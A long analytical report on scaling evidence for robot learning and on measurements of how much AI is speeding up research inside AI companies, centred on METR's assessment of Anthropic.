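In the oldest common method, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes factories full of people doing this. It is expensive because every hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The table compares this method with the alternatives.

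| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robots | The movements suit the robot exactly | Slow and expensive |
| Handheld grippers with cameras | People can record anywhere without a robot | A robot arm may be unable to follow the same path |
| Video of people working | Cheap and very varied | Hands differ from grippers, and software often has to estimate their movements |
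| Simulation | Developers can generate many scenes and robot bodies | Simulated physics differs from real physics |
| The robot's own practice | It includes the robot's own mistakes | Something has to judge which attempts succeeded |

Far less data is available for training robots than for training language models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 16 million hours to read that much. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, one of the largest robot datasets so far, come to less than 1% of that time. The largest current language models train on roughly a hundred times as much text as GPT-3. The comparison is rough because an hour of video and an hour of reading contain different kinds of information.

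Much of the raw video is also unusable. Ma and colleagues began with about 104,000 hours of first-person video and kept 50,000. They removed clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated hand positions jumped, or little happened. They then converted each hand into an imaginary gripper, using the wrist to set its position and angle and the distance between thumb and index finger to set how far it was open.

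### What a robot scaling law measures

A trend shows only that more data or computing power has helped so far, while a scaling law predicts how much the next increase will help. Researchers can test a scaling law by fitting it to results from small models and checking whether it predicts the results of larger ones.

Most robot scaling laws predict an error, such as the distance between the movement a model proposes and the one in the recording. This error can fall without the robot completing more tasks. Hong and Ren point out that a robot's own actions change what it sees next. After a small mistake, it may face a situation that is missing from the recordings because no skilled operator ever got into it. If each of 100 decisions has a 99% chance of being good enough, and one bad decision ruins the task, the robot succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per decision, it succeeds 90% of the time.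 Average error also weights all moments equally, though some matter much more than others. An error of a few millimetres rarely matters while an arm crosses a table, but it can make the arm fail to grasp a pen.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied the link between error and success using world models. The RoboJEPA model takes the current camera images and a proposed series of movements, and predicts a compressed description of what the cameras will show afterwards. The researchers give the robot a picture of the finished task. A search program proposes many series of movements, RoboJEPA predicts the result of each, and the robot begins the series whose predicted result is closest to the picture.

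Zholus and colleagues trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error in unfamiliar scenes followed the equation

L = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training and E is the error that would remain however much computing power was added. A, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The researchers fitted the equation to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the two larger ones two to three times more accurately than an ordinary power law.

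For simple simulated tasks, such as moving the arm to a given position, success also improved steadily with computing power. The relationship was much weaker when a kitchen appliance blocked the direct path. A model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion, although prediction error fell predictably with scale.

The cause was that the models had learned to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions, while getting around an obstacle requires planning further ahead. Zholus and colleagues repeated the last stage of training with ten steps and sharper images, and success then rose clearly with computing power. Avoiding the obstacle took about ten times as much training as moving the arm freely. Pushing an object took about a hundred times as much, and no model with less training managed it.

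On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them elsewhere in 27%. A model half its size achieved 60%, 30% and 21%. Each plan took several seconds to compute. Zholus and colleagues conclude that prediction error is a reliable substitute for expensive robot tests, but the obstacle experiment shows that this depends on training the model for the kind of prediction the task requires. The law also suggests that RoboJEPA has learned nearly all it can from its data, so further progress would need more varied recordings as well as larger models.

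### More data in familiar and unfamiliar rooms

Xiaomi and Ma et al. measured task completion directly. In both projects, models learned first from a large collection of human movements and then from a smaller set of robot recordings. The table compares these models with others that received the same robot training without first learning from the large collection.

| Test | Human data added | Familiar scenes | New or altered scenes |
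|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, four household tasks with real robots | 20,000 hours with handheld grippers | not reported | 26% → 75% |
| Ma and colleagues, four tasks with a real robot | 50,000 hours of video | 57.5% → 87.5% | 2.5% → 67.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, 50 simulated tasks | 50,000 hours of video | 88% → 87–89% | 8% → 43% |

RoboJEPA's real-robot trials did not compare familiar and altered scenes.

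Human data helped most when the surroundings changed. The simulated robot gained almost nothing from the data in familiar scenes, where it already did well. In the real tests by Ma and colleagues, the model without human data failed in 39 of 40 attempts when the tablecloth or lighting changed. This supports the claim that skill carries over to new places, although a new tablecloth is a much smaller change than a new home. Xiaomi's test was harder in this respect because both the rooms and the objects were new, but all four tasks, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, had appeared in the robot training.

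Xiaomi's success rate rose from 26% with no handheld-gripper data to 53% with about 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. Larger models also did better, with 61% for the smallest and 79% for the largest. Xiaomi sees no sign of saturation, but the later gains took far more data than the early ones. The company trained on over 100,000 hours, but limited computing power kept the scaling tests to about 20,000, so they don't show how much the rest added.

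In their simulated tests, Ma and colleagues found a simple law for success in altered scenes:

success rate = a + b · log₁₀(hours of video)

Each tenfold increase in video raises the success rate by the same number of percentage points. When the simulator changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height together, the success rate rose from 21.5% with 100 hours of video to 42.9% with 50,000 hours, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take almost a million times as much video as the 50,000 hours.

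Better methods can achieve the same gain with much less data. Two similar models trained on only 1,000 hours scored 52% and 54% in these altered scenes when the researchers also varied the colours and brightness of the robot training images. A comparable model trained without this variation scored 29%. A later model, which combined robot and human data and received a picture of the goal, reached 84.6%.

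The content of the data mattered as well as the quantity. Ma and colleagues compared datasets of equal length that covered either a few dozen tasks or more than 2,000. Their fitted lines imply that, with 100 hours of video, the greater variety added about 8 points against new backgrounds. Variety may also explain why 1,000 hours of human video worked better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, although the robot data included only the head camera's view. Learning to predict hand movements as well as video also helped. Models that predicted only video succeeded about 13% of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 40% when half the video came with hand movements to predict.

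After broad training, a robot also needs fewer demonstrations to learn a new task. Xiaomi Robotics' announcement page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), gives results for four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer. With less than ten hours of demonstrations per task on average, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, a well-known model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Each single-task figure comes from only ten attempts, which probably explains why success at refilling the printer fell from 70% to 60% when Xiaomi provided about four times as much data.

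Robots still do poorly on tasks for which they have had no demonstrations. Ma and colleagues gave a real robot pictures of 20 finished tasks. A model trained on 14,618 hours of robot data alone succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding about 16,000 hours of human video raised this to 26%, and adding about 46,000 hours raised it to 30.5%. With 200 attempts per model, the overall gain is probably real, but the difference between the last two could be luck. Results varied widely by task. For example, success rose from 60% to 90% at shaking a bottle but fell from 80% to 30% at lifting a block.

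Memory is another weakness. RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark that tests memory, precision, long tasks and unfamiliar instructions. The Xiaomi model and the version of HumanWAM trained only on human video each completed about 14% of attempts on it. Some of the tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier, and neither model kept a record of past images.

### Company claims and the dispute over Figure

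Several companies claim to have found scaling laws using data they collected themselves. Generalist, an American startup, published charts for its GEN-0 model in 2025 that related performance to data, model size and computing power. Dyna Robotics trained its Dyna-2 model on a million hours of human video. According to Ma and colleagues, Dyna reports a scaling law for predicting robot movements, and better task performance after robot training. Ma and colleagues describe their own work as the first fully open recipe for training on 50,000 hours of such video. They released their data, code and models, so outside researchers can check their work in a way that they cannot check the companies' scaling laws.

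In September 2026, the American company Figure published unusually detailed results for Helix 2.5, its model for humanoid robots. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园 [GeekPark], 2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, describes the tests and the dispute that followed. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots that had never collected data there. The robots made beds, folded towels and tidied away toys. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

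| Task | Successes in 140 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 | 40% |

Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A version without training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour managed about 9%.

Figure also trained models on four datasets, each twice as large as the one before. A curve fitted to the results from the three smaller datasets predicted the error for the largest almost exactly. But this was error in predicting the robot's next movement. The results GeekPark reports compare success in homes only with and without the human data, so they don't show whether each doubling produces more finished tasks. The article gives the dataset sizes only as multiples of the smallest.

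Two people from rival companies objected. Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, emphasized the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, argued that the figures prove that imitation learning does not generalize at all, because a system that generalizes should work in a new place every time.

By Ensslen's standard, a robot that failed just as often in familiar homes would also have failed to generalize. A more useful test is how much performance drops in a new place, but the reported figures include no success rate for familiar homes. The increase from 9% to 56% is good evidence that human data helped the robots in homes they had not seen. It is much weaker evidence that they could learn new tasks, because Figure had trained Helix 2.5 specifically on all three tasks.

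Zhao's objection is harder to answer, but success rates on long tasks understate how well the robots do each step. If the robot had the same chance with each towel, a 62% success rate for four towels would mean about 89% for one. Sunday reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The two companies tested under different conditions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Figure's robots are still far from reliable enough for paid work.

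### New bodies

Step 6 also requires skills to carry over between robots, and the clearest success so far is in walking. In 2025, Bo Ai and others generated about 1,000 simulated robot bodies and trained control models on different numbers of them. Adding more kinds of bodies led to broader generalization than adding more data from the same bodies. The best model also controlled real four-legged and humanoid robots it had not been trained on.

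Skill in using hands and grippers is harder to transfer to a new robot. Ma and colleagues tried to run their own model and 16 others on a simulated two-armed robot that none of them had been trained on. Nine of the 16 could not be tested, because their developers had not released a suitable model or the settings needed to convert its output, or because nobody had connected the model to that robot's controls. Four never succeeded, and the other three succeeded in 0.1%, 1.1% and 4.7% of attempts. The researchers' own model succeeded in 13.9%, helped by a shared way of describing movements and a picture of each goal.

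Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 systems and groups of methods to find out what robots can share and what engineers still have to do for each robot. They call this remaining work the embodiment gap in their paper, *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*.

- **Connecting plans to skills.** A language model may plan correctly, but the robot must already have the skills that the plan calls for.
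- **Calibration and control.** Cameras sit in different places, and controllers respond to the same command at different speeds.
- **Contact and force.** An instruction to move forward slightly may press gently with one gripper and crush or drop the object with another.
- **Safety and recovery.** The robot has to stop safely after a failure and then try again or resume.

None of the 21 had safety and recovery as its main remaining problem. Domae and colleagues stress that this means the problem has not yet become a central subject of research, not that it is solved. Assigning the categories required judgement, and three researchers working separately all agreed on the main remaining work for only 10 of the 21. But the survey identifies a real problem with success rates, which is that they don't measure how much work engineers did. Two robots can both succeed 80% of the time even if engineers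 set up one in an afternoon and spent weeks adjusting the other.

Domae and colleagues therefore want developers to report the extra data, adjustments and human interventions behind each result. Ai and colleagues similarly want developers to explain what they mean by an "unseen" robot. A robot that differs from the training robots only in arm length is a much easier test than one with a different kind of hand, and a few minutes of practice on the new body can make a large difference to the result.

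The same problem arises even if a company uses only one type of robot. Motors wear out, sensors drift and replacement parts differ slightly, so each robot's body gradually changes. A model that adapts well to other bodies might also keep an ageing robot working.

### Robots that improve by practice

A robot that only imitates people learns little about its own mistakes, but it can learn about them through practice. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of using this experience, including RECAP, which Physical Intelligence developed in 2025.

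1. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over when it gets into trouble.
2. A separate model estimates whether each action made success more or less likely than expected.
3. The robot model trains on the demonstrations, its own attempts and the corrections, with a label that marks each action as better or worse than expected.
4. When the robot returns to work, its instructions ask for the better kind of action.

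RECAP lets the robot learn from failures without copying them. Physical Intelligence reported that it more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the company's hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry.

Other methods use a world model to guide practice. RAMP, from an earlier version of GigaBrain, predicts future scenes and how close the robot is to finishing, and gives both predictions to the robot model. World-VLA-Loop uses the robot's failures to improve the world model, and the robot model then practises inside it. This resembles the feedback loops in software agents, but success is harder to check because a robot usually has to judge it from images.

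Robots also need people to intervene and reset the scene during practice, and people often repeat the process for every task. The results are therefore good evidence that robots can improve after their first training, but not that they can do so without human supervision.

### Will robotics follow language models?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate large amounts of internet text, then selected better text, and finally used reinforcement learning to make them more reliable. Vedder places robotics between the first two stages and describes it as "science rich and data poor", because researchers know from language models that scale works but lack a comparable supply of data.

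Vedder thinks reinforcement learning is the missing stage in robot training, since people cannot correct robots by hand on every new task. Vedder is highly confident that the solution is to copy real scenes into conventional physics simulators, let robots practise there and then return them to the real world. Vedder cites GPT-6 Astra as evidence that general models are already moving into robotics. After training that included human video and remote-control recordings, the model could control robots on basic tasks without further training.

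Others argue that the physical world makes robotics different. The roboticist Ken Goldberg describes a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. He argues that ordinary engineering must first make robots reliable enough to work, and that useful data will accumulate only as they work. Domae and colleagues add that descriptions of contact are hard to share between robots, because gripper shapes, materials and controllers differ and data on these differences are difficult to collect at scale. Deformable objects add to the difficulty because their shape keeps changing as the robot handles them. Domae and colleagues think that with enough data, future systems may learn descriptions of contact that are useful across different robots.

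The scaling experiments favour Vedder's account of the early stages. Human recordings have proved a usable substitute for scarce robot data, and larger amounts have helped across two or three orders of magnitude. The experiments do not test the prediction about simulated practice. That prediction is most likely to fail for tasks involving physical contact, because a robot can learn to exploit errors in a simulator's physics.

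One of the 20 tasks that Ma and colleagues set was to plug a cable into a power strip. This requires precise alignment, the right amount of force and a correction when the plug catches on the edge. All four versions of their model failed every attempt, 40 in total. If practice in simulation taught a robot to do this reliably with unfamiliar cables and sockets, that would be strong evidence for Vedder's view.

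## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents to develop new models, so their records can show whether agents speed up real AI research (step 4) and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups (step 5). Tests with fixed tasks can't show either, because they leave out most of the work between an idea and a finished model. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published figures about its own work and in 2026 let METR examine internal data.

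### Anthropic's code and staff survey

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

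The company's evidence on code quality is favourable, but it comes mostly from Claude's own assessments and staff opinion. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

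Some of the extra code does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have put up with the errors, so it didn't necessarily save four years of labour.

In a March 2026 survey, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

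Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, whether coding, thinking or in meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

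### From lines of code to research progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the code figure to estimate the uplift in three steps, without relying on people's impressions of their own speed.

1. Engineers merged 8 times as much code, so M = 8.
2. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI (β = 0.5) and that AI helps with nothing else. A researcher's total output then rises by a factor of M^β = 8^0.5, or about 2.83.
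3. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77.

Eight times as much code would therefore make research less than twice as fast.

The second step gives an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 under either of two assumptions about how coding relates to other work. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will have spent more time coding, and each hour need only be about five times as productive. The uplift depends much more on β, which Kwa set at about the middle of what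 colleagues found reasonable. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the same formula would give 1.9, and at 70% it would give 4.3.

The table shows how other changes affect the result. Its last column applies the third step to each uplift.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 2.83 | 1.8 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
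| The same, and AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Basic calculation, and AI makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 | 1.9 |
| Median answer in Anthropic's survey | 4 | 2.1 |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's first trial with open-source developers, who wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, and the trial used much older models. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it then more than tripled by the second quarter of 2026.

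A more serious problem is code that works but hardly advances the research. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for one check, which nobody would have done by hand. Researchers may also write more code than they need because coding has become more fun. After allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

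### Code and finished software at other companies

Studies of other firms suggest that code volume can rise without a matching rise in finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some reassurance about quality, although such a target also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

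According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep up either.

These two figures imply a β of about 0.25 in Kwa's formula, because 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. If code contributed as little to research at Anthropic, eight times as much code would give an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 2.8. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and a research result differs from a software release. But it is a good reason to prefer measures of finished work over measures of code.

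One likely cause of the gap is that people still have to review what AI writes. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep pace with Claude, and it now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The rate at which a company's models improve is more relevant to steps 4 and 5 than any count of code. METR studied this rate at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

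METR saw measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. On its timeline, METR dated each model that Anthropic never released to when most of the company's employees could start working with it.

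The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

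Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this partly on the index and partly on evidence Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

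Without human direction, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's findings are therefore mainly about people working with AI, which is enough for step 4.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose when this affected its findings. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

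The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can examine the trend in the index and try other ways of fitting it. But they have to rely on METR for the cause of the acceleration and for its finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Seeing the evidence might not settle either question, since METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

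METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. METR noted that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

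### Why progress sped up

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It reached the figure by elimination and judgement. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. Cotra notes that METR's detailed reasons are among the redacted material.

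A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from a method other companies already used. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the change at OpenAI, so they may not be needed to explain the change at Anthropic either.

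This explanation is consistent with the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, because the rest of the industry had already been through the change. It is also consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The two accounts differ on why the faster rate has lasted. The public scores don't show which is right, because OpenAI's faster rate lasted too.

Part of the acceleration may also be a jump when Anthropic moved to a larger kind of model. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores fitted well with a jump at the first Mythos model followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would support step 1 more than step 4. A jump alone is unlikely, because METR's data on unreleased models show that scores kept rising quickly afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from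 about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that researchers have become faster but argues that METR gives AI too much credit. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is a different quantity. In Greenblatt's equation, if labour and experimental computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect on research speed, and computing power accounts for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

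For step 5, Tadepalli is right to treat the extra computing power separately, because that step is about what happens when a company can't add chips. But AI may also have caused that increase, since Anthropic might not have bought the computing power if its researchers had not become so productive.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra reverses Kwa's approach, starting with METR's result and asking how large the uplift must be to produce it. If better algorithms and more training compute each contribute half of the progress in models, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

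Research on algorithms also needs experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so if only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Research that is two to three times faster therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so labour has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is therefore a tenfold increase in labour.

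That is close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI accounts for nearly all of the acceleration and that experimental computing power stayed on its earlier trend. If computing power rose as much as labour did, an uplift of two to three times would be enough to explain the acceleration at the start, which is about what Kwa estimated for the spring. Public data are therefore consistent with an uplift anywhere from roughly twofold to roughly tenfold, and most of the difference depends on figures for experimental computing power that Anthropic has not published.

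### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

During 2026, the company's public statements moved closer to the threshold of a doubling in research speed. In April, it described the acceleration as well short of that. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and describing a higher true figure as plausible. Using one of the report's leading indicators, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97.

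METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on anything it had observed in current models.

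All these estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter scientifically. The review is more useful as evidence of how little an outsider can learn from a public report when the estimate is so close to the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also published some figures about their own work. A METR note (2026) by two economists who worked on the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues lists OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 among the useful recent disclosures. The savings Google measured from AlphaEvolve are much smaller than the acceleration METR estimates at Anthropic.

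Naam found that OpenAI's agents improved more slowly on internal work than benchmarks would predict, which raises a doubt about METR's result. If the same were true at Anthropic, its index could rise twice as fast while its models became only slightly more useful to its researchers.

METR accepts part of this objection, since it limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader ability uncertain. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching the maximum. But METR did not rely on benchmarks alone. Cotra describes the redacted material as a wide range of further evidence for acceleration. Naam's criticism would apply much less to the estimates of algorithmic progress in particular. Benchmark tasks may also resemble AI research more than they resemble most office work, because much of that research consists of running experiments with measurable results.

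### A one-time speed-up or a self-strengthening loop

Step 4 could be true at Anthropic while step 5 is false. The METR economists say that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to the making of AI, which already exists. Others use the term only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that develops its successors without people. The economists avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they think bottlenecks could also make one fade.

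dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's index scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. If the speed-up was a one-time change, scores should rise by about another 29 points by October 2027. If the rate increases by the same proportion again, they should rise by about 55. A smaller increase in the rate, from 29 to 35 points a year, would be too small to detect given the uncertainty in METR's present estimates.

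The slope of a company's scores can still mislead on its own. Ideas get harder to find, so a company whose scores rise at a constant rate may already be relying on a growing contribution from AI, as Cotra's calculation implies. A steeper rise could equally come from more chips. A test therefore has to measure each step in the loop as well as the final result.

Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better models do more research labour, more labour adds to the research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. The third link may also be somewhat stronger, since reinforcement learning let the same effort produce more progress.

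A shortage of computing power would appear at the second link. Davidson argues that extra labour has already made Anthropic about twice as fast without such a shortage, which is evidence against economists who expect bottlenecks to limit progress early. Tadepalli's argument weakens this inference. If Anthropic also bought much more computing power for its experiments during that time, its record can't show how much labour alone would have sped it up.

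### Measurements for the next year

The table sets out what three measurements would look like in each case. All three have to allow for growth in staff and chips.

| Measurement | One-time speed-up | Self-strengthening loop |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain on the capability index | Stays level or falls | Keeps rising |
| Extra uplift that each new model gives researchers | Shrinks | Stays large or grows |
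| Computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score | Falls at a steady rate | Falls faster each year |

Anthropic already has most of what the first and third rows require. The index needs harder benchmarks before the current ones become too easy to measure further progress. It also needs the dates when employees first used each model, because public releases come later. The third row depends on the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted. That row is probably the best single guide to step 5, because it separates the effect of better software from that of larger computers.

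The second row requires a new kind of trial. METR's later trial with developers ran into trouble because many of them refused to work without AI. A company could instead randomly assign each research project to use either its newest model or the previous one, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model the team used. Researchers would give up much less by joining such a trial, and it would measure the gain from one model to the next, which is the quantity required for the growth models.

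Some figures that are easier to collect would also help. The share of time that Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would be a useful input to Kwa's model, because it would show whether more code can replace other research work or is held up by it. Companies could supply this figure if they tracked how researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues propose. For the dispute over causes, the most useful figure would be the growth in computing power used for experiments, measured separately from the computing power used for training and serving customers.

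Outside observers can also compare companies, but they need to look at each one separately because combined figures can mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up more of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. Todd would count it as an acceleration if Anthropic kept growing nearly tenfold a year after it came to dominate the total.

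Looking at each company separately also allows a direct test of nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's progress already sped up once, when it trained models to reason, and its agents are now far better than they were in 2024. If agents are driving progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should start improving faster a second time. If they don't, and OpenAI's researchers use agents just as heavily, Anthropic's acceleration will look more like the result of adopting a method that OpenAI adopted first.

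## Robots at work and the building of more machines

Even fast AI research depends on chips, power stations and data centres that people build. Step 9 is the claim that machines can do this building and so increase their own supply of chips, power and robots. Nobody has tried to automate all of this work, so the evidence comes from robots in paid work and from factories and laboratories that already need few people.

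### Humanoid robots in paid work

Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). About 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The other 30%, about 7,500 robots, went into real work.

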